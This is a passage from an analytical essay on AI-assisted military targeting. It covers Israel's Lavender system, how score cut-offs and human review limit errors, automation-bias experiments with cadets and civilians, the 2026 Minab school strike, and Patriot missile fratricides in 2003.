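A strike of this kind depends on inferring that the marked man is a militant, that the phone the software follows is his, and that he is at home. If each inference is right nine times in ten and the errors are unrelated, all three are right in about 73 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Other officers described the army bombing homes when the target was somewhere else.

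The IDF rejects this picture, and the Post's investigation supports parts of both accounts.

| | Officers who spoke to +972, April 2024 | The Israeli military's position | People who spoke to the Post, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 | Cross-references intelligence on known operatives | Scores people on how likely they are to be members |
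| Number of people marked | Up to 37,000 | No such kill list exists | No figure |
| Errors | About 10 per cent | No figure, but the tools raise accuracy | No overall figure |
| Human check | About 20 seconds for junior suspects, to confirm that the target was male | An analyst independently examines every target | Three minutes to five hours, but at times only a check that the target was male |

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the military and its critics largely agree about what the tools do and differ mainly in how they describe them. That argument is fair for the Gospel but harder to accept for Lavender, because a database that cross-references reports does something different from software that rates strangers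 by their resemblance to militants.

In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an officer who gave his name as "Col. Yoav" and headed the data science centre of the Israeli military's Unit 8200 described a system that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not call the system Lavender, so the military's denial could still be true of Lavender. But three people told the Post that Lavender produced such scores. Their accounts and the lecture together are better evidence than the denial, which does not mention the lecture.

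B. gave 37,000 as the peak size of the list, which changed all the time, and not as the number of people the army attacked. The officers also disagreed about dates. Some said that the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, while another recalled that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. These accounts are not enough to work out how many people died because of a score.

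As for the review in seconds, Kahn and colleagues write that the early claim was probably incorrect, and they cite the Post. The Post's article does show that 20 seconds was not the general rule. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender. The army cut this to one when the war began, which still takes longer than 20 seconds. But the article also quotes a soldier who said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction at all. The officers in +972's report had attached the 20 seconds only to junior suspects early in the war. Very short reviews therefore probably happened in some units for some weeks, and Kahn and colleagues are right only about the army as a whole. (How much any review can catch is a separate matter, and the next section takes it up.)

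### Who sets the cut-off

Suppose an army scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 belong to an armed group. With a strict cut-off, the list of possible targets includes 50 per cent of the members and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. With a loose one, it includes 90 per cent and 2 per cent respectively.

| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members on the list | 10,000 | 18,000 | 8,000 |
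| Others on the list | 980 | 19,600 | 18,620 |
| Total | 10,980 | 37,600 | 26,620 |
| Share who are members | 91% | 48% | 30% |

(The figures are invented, and it is a coincidence that 37,600 is close to the peak reported for Lavender.)

As with the drone's alerts on rare military vehicles, a small error rate among a very large number of civilians produces many errors. A commander should ask for the figures in the last column, because about half the names on the loose list belong to members, but only three in ten of the names added by loosening it do.

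An accuracy figure also applies only to the cut-off at which it was measured. Analysts who checked a sample from the strict list would find about 91 per cent of the names correct. Officers might keep quoting that figure after someone loosened the cut-off and the true share fell to 48 per cent.

Something like this may have happened with Lavender. According to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, so the army approved the system for sweeping use. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. The Guardian, which spoke to the same officers, reported that Unit 8200 also adjusted the algorithm during the first weeks (the AI Incident Database reproduces the report). Outsiders do not know which threshold was used for the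 sample, so the 90 per cent figure may apply to a list that the army soon stopped using.

In these accounts, data scientists chose a threshold and officers lowered it under pressure from their superiors. B. said the software then began to propose police officers and civil defence workers, such as rescue crews. Lowering the threshold from strict to loose puts 18,620 more non-members at risk, without anyone having to know their names. This is a targeting decision, though it may look like a technical adjustment to the people who make it. A reviewer can later remove individuals from the list but has no say in how many non-members the software puts on it.

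With Lavender, the army made a general rule about scores, and software determined which men met it. An operator who lets an autonomous weapon attack a whole type of target makes a similar decision. The difference is that with Lavender a person could still refuse each name, but the less that person has to check, the smaller this difference becomes.

Lowering the cut-off without lowering the limit on civilian deaths per target also increases the number of civilians whom the rules permit the army to kill. +972's sources said that after 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank, as a target it could bomb at home. Two of them said that it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. B. recalled a time when the limit dropped to five, which ruled out bombing many homes when the whole family was in. The IDF denies that it assesses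 strikes by category and says that it weighs each one individually.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israel's commanders accepted. They are arguing against the idea that the machine was in charge, and the evidence about cut-offs supports them. Their conclusion also implies that keeping humans in charge of the decision to kill does not guarantee restraint, since humans chose these levels.

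B. defended the software on different grounds, saying he had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger distort judgement and a formula applies the same weights to everyone. But the people who chose the cut-off and the civilian limits were working in the same weeks and the same mood, so their anger could still have influenced targeting. Two of the officers who spoke to +972 used the word "revenge", one about the atmosphere in the army and the other about the number of civilian deaths it accepted.

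Armies can apply cut-offs to buildings as well. One soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software counted the phones connected to a nearby tower and divided that number by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the building got a green light and went to a commander for a decision.

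Suppose 6,000 of a district's 10,000 residents have stayed. If half of them are children without phones and a third of the adults' phones are off, the tower counts 2,000 phones. The software then reports 20 per cent occupancy and shows green, although 60 per cent of the residents are at home. According to Longreads (2023), one of +972's sources claimed in 2023 that the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". That may have been true of some strikes, but not of strikes that relied on such phone counts.

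### Why the errors are hard to find

If software mistakes a haystack for a truck, an analyst can find the error by looking at the picture again. A man's membership of an armed group can't be seen directly, and although the analyst can consult more records, these may be the same kind of indirect evidence that produced the score, such as a record of another phone call to the same cousin.

The training examples can be wrong too. A source who worked with the data scientists behind Lavender told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. The software then learned to associate rescue workers' communication patterns with militants.

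The same looseness may have affected the test. The sample check measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many people who did not fight. For example, if analysts checked 300 marked people and counted 270 as affiliated, the result would be 90 per cent. If 40 of those 270 were policemen or clerks, only 230 of the 300, or 77 per cent, would be fighters. A larger sample would not correct this 13-point gap, because it would reduce only chance error, which is already just three or four percentage points either way with 300 people. No outside body has audited the army's figure.

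A strike seldom shows whether the target was correctly identified. The bomb destroys the house along with the documents and phones in it, and a body in civilian clothes looks the same whether or not the man was a militant. An army can reopen a case if it captures records or if relatives persuade it to investigate. On 30 November 2026 +972 published an analysis by Sebastian Ben Daniel of AI's part in the bombing. According to a summary by TRT Haber, a Turkish state broadcaster that is openly hostile to Israel, he writes that when the army killed people after a flag from the software, it recorded them all as terrorists. If that is right, the army's records would show almost no errors, however many there were. And if engineers ever added those records to the training data, the software would be trained on its past mistakes as if they were confirmed examples.

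The summary adds that by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks. The IDF says that it thoroughly investigates exceptional incidents, but such investigations would tend to miss a wrongly marked man whose death looks like every other strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI in 2024, finds no sign that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. It also cautions that nobody can fully check the reported claims without access to the systems.

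Errors can arise long before a person or building is scored. Two former senior commanders told the Post that an internal audit had found some of the army's Arabic-language software inaccurate because it could not interpret slang. Hamas members used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these coded conversations from ones about fruit. Analysts could open a prediction to see the information behind it, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so those commanders could not single out algorithmic findings for extra caution.

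Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists and hired engineers, who made up 60 per cent of its staff by October 2023. Two former commanders blamed this shift in part for the failure to foresee the 7 October attack. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. The commanders may be exaggerating, since people who lose an argument inside an organization often blame the winners for later disasters. Still, the episode bears on the promise of better situational awareness, because the unit had collected the crucial information and an analyst had understood it, but it did not reach the people who could act on it.

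Human analysts can also mark people on thin evidence. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarizes testimony that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published in October 2026. A former soldier said the army had brought reservists with no intelligence experience into its targeting directorate to look for minor targets. He said they marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook, and he believed that some of those people were Hamas members and some were fighters. His account weakens the claim that software alone made the targeting careless, because it describes people applying equally loose criteria by hand.

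A fair judgement of Lavender would therefore need an error rate for people doing the same job, which the published accounts do not give. The army could measure both error rates by drawing cases at random from above and below the cut-off and asking experienced analysts, who do not see the scores, to record what evidence of fighting they find. Some cases would remain undecided and should be counted separately. The work would take perhaps several hours for each person assessed, and the army had turned to Lavender to avoid spending that time on junior suspects.

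## How much a human approval checks

People who worked with Lavender have described approvals that took 20 seconds and others that took five hours. A record of who authorized a strike would not show the difference. The safety of decision support is limited by how well the reviewer can catch the machine's mistakes. More time helps, but a reviewer who trusts the machine may check very little in an hour, and even a suspicious one can find only the errors that the available evidence reveals.

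### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves an attack on a water truck because software has labelled it an ammunition carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. An analyst may never look at the building beside a depot because the software has not drawn a box around it.

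Kahn and colleagues think algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, can do as much harm as automation bias. They say automation bias gets more attention partly because current AI's mistakes tend to look plausible. In targeting, aversion can also kill, because software produces warnings as well as nominations. Wrongly rejecting a nomination at least spares someone, but an officer who dismisses a correct alert about children in a house may kill them, just as he might by accepting a false label.

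There is evidence that people check a machine less carefully as it gets better. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of the research, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Experience can lead a reviewer to check less, even if he isn't lazy. Suppose he handles 50 nominations a day. If one in ten is wrong, he encounters about five mistakes a day and has good reason to keep looking. If one in a thousand is wrong, he encounters one about every 20 working days, with hundreds of careful checks in between that find nothing. He will probably start to check less, which does little harm until the machine's accuracy drops.

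The figures in this table are invented, but they show how that can go.

| | Wrong nominations in 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre software, alert reviewers | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Better software, trusting reviewers | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| The better software after conditions change | 100 | 10% | 90 |

Better software reduces the number of wrong approvals from 50 to 18, even though the reviewers have become much worse at catching mistakes. But if the enemy starts moving in civilian vehicles and the software goes back to making 100 mistakes, reviewers who have learned to trust it will let 90 of them through. So a commander who replaces mediocre software with good software is safer in familiar conditions but less protected in unfamiliar ones, which are common in war.

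### Cadets, civilians and the shape of a wing

Few researchers have measured any of this with military personnel, and the main evidence begins with a study of civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. In China and Russia they surveyed only city dwellers. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Participants also knew very little about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

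In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wingtips and its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. They gave an answer, then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a person, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

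The measure of automation bias covered only AI advice given in the five easier rounds, in which the participant could see enough to work out the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
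| Chance of following wrong advice, from the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all rounds counted, whether the advice was right or wrong. The regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, covers only the rounds with wrong advice. Those are about half of the total, so the regression's percentages are about twice as high for the same behaviour. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

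This result is encouraging but less certain than the first comparison suggests. Each person played several rounds, and someone who trusts the AI in one round will probably trust it in the next, so 516 rounds provide less evidence than 516 separate people would. The difference remains in the regression, which accounts for this, but with a margin of error of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

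The figure of about 45 per cent for algorithm aversion is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, and much more often than they followed wrong advice. They count not switching answers as rejection, but a person whose first answer was already right has no reason to switch. They write that they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the participant, but the counts do not fit that. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds, so about 520 of these rounds would have had advice. The 516 rounds in the results are therefore probably all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant.

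The advice was probably right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If the cadets were right at first as often as in practice, they needed no change in about 199 of those rounds. The advice could have helped in the other 59, and the cadets switched in 29 of them, so they rejected useful advice about half the time. The same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 80 per cent for the public. These estimates are crude, because practice had no time limit, but they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at taking good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

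The public's practice score was 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce with only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser who might know better. The cadets could do the task, and that ability may protect people from automation bias better than warnings about AI do. However, practice scores did not significantly predict automation bias in the regression.

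Kahn and colleagues also credit the cadets with well-calibrated trust, because they switched answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. The public hardly distinguished between the two. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a description that had no bearing on the adviser's accuracy. Reviewers in a headquarters will also depend on what they are told about a system's test results, and the previous section showed that people can keep citing an accuracy figure after the conditions it was measured under have changed.

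Of the 529 cadets whom the course director invited, 236 volunteered in return for a very small number of bonus points. They identified aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. They were American students at one academy, while the public came from nine countries, so any difference could reflect nationality or selection as well as training. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues argue correctly that recognizing an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but willingness to take an AI's advice might well have changed.

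The experiment has two further limits that matter for targeting. It did not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after advice had prompted them. Its AI was also wrong about half the time, whereas Lyell and Coiera's review associates weak checking with reliable systems. The cadets resisted this unreliable AI over ten rounds, but nobody has tested whether they would still check a reliable one after weeks of use.

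### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Participants in two experiments had to judge under uncertainty whether images showed enemy combatants or civilians, and then decide whether to kill. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. Although the robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their judgements in most of those cases, and their performance became substantially worse. Their confidence also depended on whether the robot agreed with them. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and making it more humanlike raised trust only modestly.

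An invented example shows how random advice makes decisions worse. Someone gets 70 of 100 decisions right, and a robot disagrees with 50 of the 100, chosen at random. He was right in about 35 of those 50 and wrong in about 15. If he gives in two times out of three, he changes about 23 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 10 wrong ones, so he ends with 57 right. The robot's agreement with the other 50 may have made him more confident, though it gave him no information.

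These participants often gave in, whereas the cadets hardly ever did. The samples and tasks differ, so any explanation is partly a guess, but the most likely one is that the cadets could check for themselves. In the easier rounds they could compare a visible wing with a guide. Holbrook's participants had to decide without being sure what they had seen, and a confident second opinion is hard to resist without a way to test it.

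If so, the value of human approval depends on the kind of target. An analyst with a clear picture of a tank is in a similar position to the cadets. An officer who must decide from phone records whether a man belongs to an armed group is closer to Holbrook's participants, and may defer to a score because he has no better evidence.

### Minutes per target

Deference gets worse when people are short of time, and the time available is simple to calculate:

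minutes per case = reviewers × minutes in a shift ÷ cases per day

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day, and 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift. Together they have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes for each nomination. Five reviewers would have 3.6 minutes for each. If each reviewer spends two hours of the shift eating, answering the radio and briefing the next shift, the figures fall to 12 minutes and 3 minutes.

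If an AI system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and human reviewers catch half of the errors, the other 50 get through. If the reviewers reject no correct nominations, they approve 950 targets, and one in 19 is a mistake. The approved list has a reviewer's name beside every target, including the 50 mistakes, so an officer can't use the names to tell which targets are wrong.

A commander might respond by requiring two approvals for each target. If each reviewer catches half of the errors, and the two make unrelated mistakes, only 25 of the 100 wrong nominations get through. But if 20 reviewers examine every target twice, they have 7.2 minutes per examination instead of 14.4. If having less time reduces the share that each one catches from 50 to 30 per cent, 49 errors get through (100 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 50 under a single approval. The second approval may even do harm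 if each reviewer is less careful because he knows about the other.

Witnesses at a September 2026 hearing on this subject in Washington, held by the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their warning is arithmetically sound, at least for target nominations that arrive faster than staff can examine them.

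Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues more broadly that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add to the load on someone already under stress. Her best example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual correction makes crashes more likely.

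The catapult example shows that human control is not always safer, but targeting lacks the features that make the catapult suitable for automation. Everyone agrees on what a successful launch looks like, and the Navy knows within seconds whether the computer got it right. After thousands of launches, engineers can calculate how often the computer fails. The accounts from Gaza suggest that after a strike on a suspected militant, the military often cannot tell whether the target was correctly identified. Kahn concludes that armed forces should concentrate on testing, training and doctrine, and she does not call for removing people from decisions to kill.

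A person in the loop may also be unable to do anything useful. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that the person may not understand the system, may not be able to watch every relevant step, may be too slow to intervene, or may be subject to automation bias. They still think that a human check can prevent deaths. They imagine software that flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard who looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. The guard succeeds because he can test the software's claim against the video. If he had received only a red dot and a score, he would have had to accept or reject the claim without testing it.

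### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

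The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, some of whom took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The following sequence draws on that investigation and on Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026).

| When | What happened |
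|---|---|
| By 2017 | Builders complete walls and entrances that separate the school from the base |
| 2018 | A commercial satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices changes and records them in a system with no link to the main database |
| 2025 | The Trump administration ends the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm |
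| February 2026 | Staff load the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it becomes a recommended target for the first day |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

The officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed human analysts for missing the changes in the images. According to the later account, at least one analyst had seen the changes, but the analyst's remarks sat in the wrong computer system for about seven years. In Uruzgan, too, somebody had noticed the children, but the information did not reach the person who needed it.

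It is unclear what the planners' satellite images showed. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had relied on images that were seven years old and did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown it, since commercial ones from 2018 show its walls and pitch. Perhaps the images were older than reported, or the planners saw a building and a yard and did not recognize a school. A newer image would have helped in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

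The Los Angeles Times lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews as the people traditionally involved in a strike. If six people each had an even chance of spotting an error, and each looked at something different, the error would get past all six about once in 64 times. But if all six accept the same database entry, having more people does not help catch an error in it. A lawyer who is told that a building is a Guard headquarters can give a correct opinion about attacking a headquarters even if the building is something else.

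Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed the lack of a review to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine, and they typically included mapping the civilian surroundings, the step that seems most likely to reveal a school. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the preceding year, but officials told Bloomberg it is unclear whether a review would have caught this error.

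Nobody has published evidence that software misidentified the Minab school or chose it independently. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, makes the same point and adds that Admiral Cooper of Central Command said people kept the final decision on what to attack. People had also misclassified the building years earlier. Much of the first coverage nonetheless connected the strike with the Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI, as the title of Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, suggests.

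Officials described two ways Maven may have contributed. It cut the time staff needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. They also said that some personnel relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

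If the officials are right, Minab was an error of omission, in which the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, when the system may never have been checking it. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error, which can occur even when the software works correctly, if its users are wrong about what it does.

The same thing could have happened without AI. In 1999, long before Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence staff had mistaken its location for that of another building, and the databases that should have caught the mistake did not have the embassy's current address. But hours of manual preparation gave staff some chance to question an entry, and Maven removed most of those hours. It is impossible to know whether anyone would have used the time that way.

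United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd the same day were war crimes. President Trump said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened at Minab.

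The Pentagon's report could settle some of these questions, particularly how long each person looked at the file and what they saw. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, however, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Until it appears, accounts of AI's role depend on people who may have reasons to blame the software, the cuts or each other.

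### What might make a check worth more

Armed forces accept better training more readily than any other remedy, and the cadets' results give it some support. Kahn and colleagues caution that they cannot prove training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and these cadets were also better at the task. A fairer test would randomly assign some cadets to a course on automation bias and then test everyone several months later.

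Training in how a particular system works might matter more than general lessons about AI. The staff at Central Command who expected Maven to catch stale records needed to know that it didn't. Wood and Rebera instead want to cultivate practical judgement, a trained sense of what a situation calls for that they say no rulebook can capture. Experienced officers do seem to have this sense, but Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as limited. An officer may use it well on the fifth case of a shift and have little left by the fiftieth, so their remedy also depends on limiting the number of cases.

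Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The machine's label then can't influence that first judgement, and a headquarters can count how often reviewers change their minds and check whether the changes are improvements. Both experiments used this procedure, but the cadets mostly kept their answers while Holbrook's participants mostly abandoned theirs. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the practice helps. They do show that it is not enough when people are unsure of their first answer.

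Reviewers in targeting also cannot easily judge a building independently of the software's advice, because they know it would not be on their screen unless the software had nominated it. A headquarters could get around this by mixing in buildings that it knows to be harmless. If it planted 40 of them among the day's nominations and reviewers approved 12, it would know that they were missing about 30 per cent of such errors. Airport security does something similar when its software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. Before a headquarters tried this, engineers would have to make sure that the planted cases could not reach the system that sends orders to aircraft.

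Independent sources of information address the problem more directly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about an output and verify it themselves. The machine's own explanations may not do this. According to the same research, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

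A source is independent of another only if it could contradict it. A second analyst who opens the same database entry is not an independent source, and neither is a language model that summarizes it. For Minab, a recent photograph or the 2019 remarks would have been independent. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. They may well save lives, particularly if they can search systems that used to be separate. They also give staff more reason to assume that Maven would have warned them of a problem, as some already did. The tool will need to show what it searched and when, or users will trust a clean result more than they should.

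Rules could also set a minimum time for each approval. With a minimum of 20 minutes, 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts can approve at most 720 targets a day, and five can approve 180. The minimum therefore limits the pace of a campaign, so commanders will resist it. It would prevent approvals made in seconds but would not ensure that reviewers used the time well, because a tired reviewer can look at a screen for 20 minutes without opening a second source.

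The Minab case suggests a less time-consuming rule for buildings. The main database held the wrong classification for years, so it could have been corrected well before the last days of February. The Pentagon could give every entry an expiry date, after which the software could not nominate a fixed site until a person had compared the entry with a recent image and recorded what they saw. At 14.4 minutes a site, 20 people could check 1,000 sites in a day, or over a month of peacetime by each spending about 40 minutes per working day. The software would only have to compare two dates, which it can do reliably, and a person with time to look would decide the harder question of what the building is.

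## Weapons that finish the attack themselves

Forces do not strike a target on an approval list until an officer approves it. Some weapons instead fire unless an operator stops them. The Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, can work either way, depending on how its crew sets it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

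### Two modes, one missile

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where each object the radar follows appears as a symbol on a screen. Software compares the object's flight with stored descriptions and labels it an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the battery's two settings as semi-automatic, in which a person has to authorize each launch, and automatic, in which the battery launches unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

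John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years, traces the Patriot missile system's automatic mode to Safeguard, which the Army built in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken launch would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft and airliners also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

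That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepting one involves too many steps in too little time for a person to approve each, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley thinks the Army came out of that war far too pleased with Patriot and began to trust the automatic mode without question. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the danger but could not persuade the Army.

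Patriot also failed in the opposite way in that war. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) describes how a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The computer's clock drifted further the longer it ran, and after about 100 hours it was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running for so long. A rule requiring human approval would not have helped, because the crew had no target to approve.

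### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men aboard.

The crew of the Patriot battery had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), says that a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. In principle, they could have discovered in several ways that it was an RAF Tornado.

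| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see |
| Unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Wider picture of the airspace from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
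| Waiting for the track to change | The software would probably have changed its label as the Tornado's path changed, but crews had learned to fire early |

The software applied the wrong label because its description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent also fitted it. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Blanchard and Bruun call the stored description by which an autonomous weapon recognizes its targets a "target profile". Deciding how broad to make a profile is much like choosing the cut-off for a score. A broad profile catches an unusual missile but also includes more friendly aircraft. The people who set it may do so years earlier and far from the battery.

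The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation from headquarters, and identification procedures. US Central Command's conclusion was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that it attributed the mistake to the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The findings can both be true, because a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the launch, but the lack of one should not have been enough to cause it.

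According to the British account, the Patriot crew launched the missile, although the case is often used as an example of a machine firing by itself and Hawley connects both shootings with the automatic mode. The account describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters. If the account is right, people made the final decision and had a full minute to do so, but they had almost no information that could have contradicted the label.

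### The Hornet

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the control system stayed in automatic mode. The system could classify a track and select it for attack, but no missile would fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down Lieutenant Nathan White's US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala as he was flying back to his aircraft carrier. There are two accounts of how it happened.

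The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives US Central Command's version. A Patriot battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

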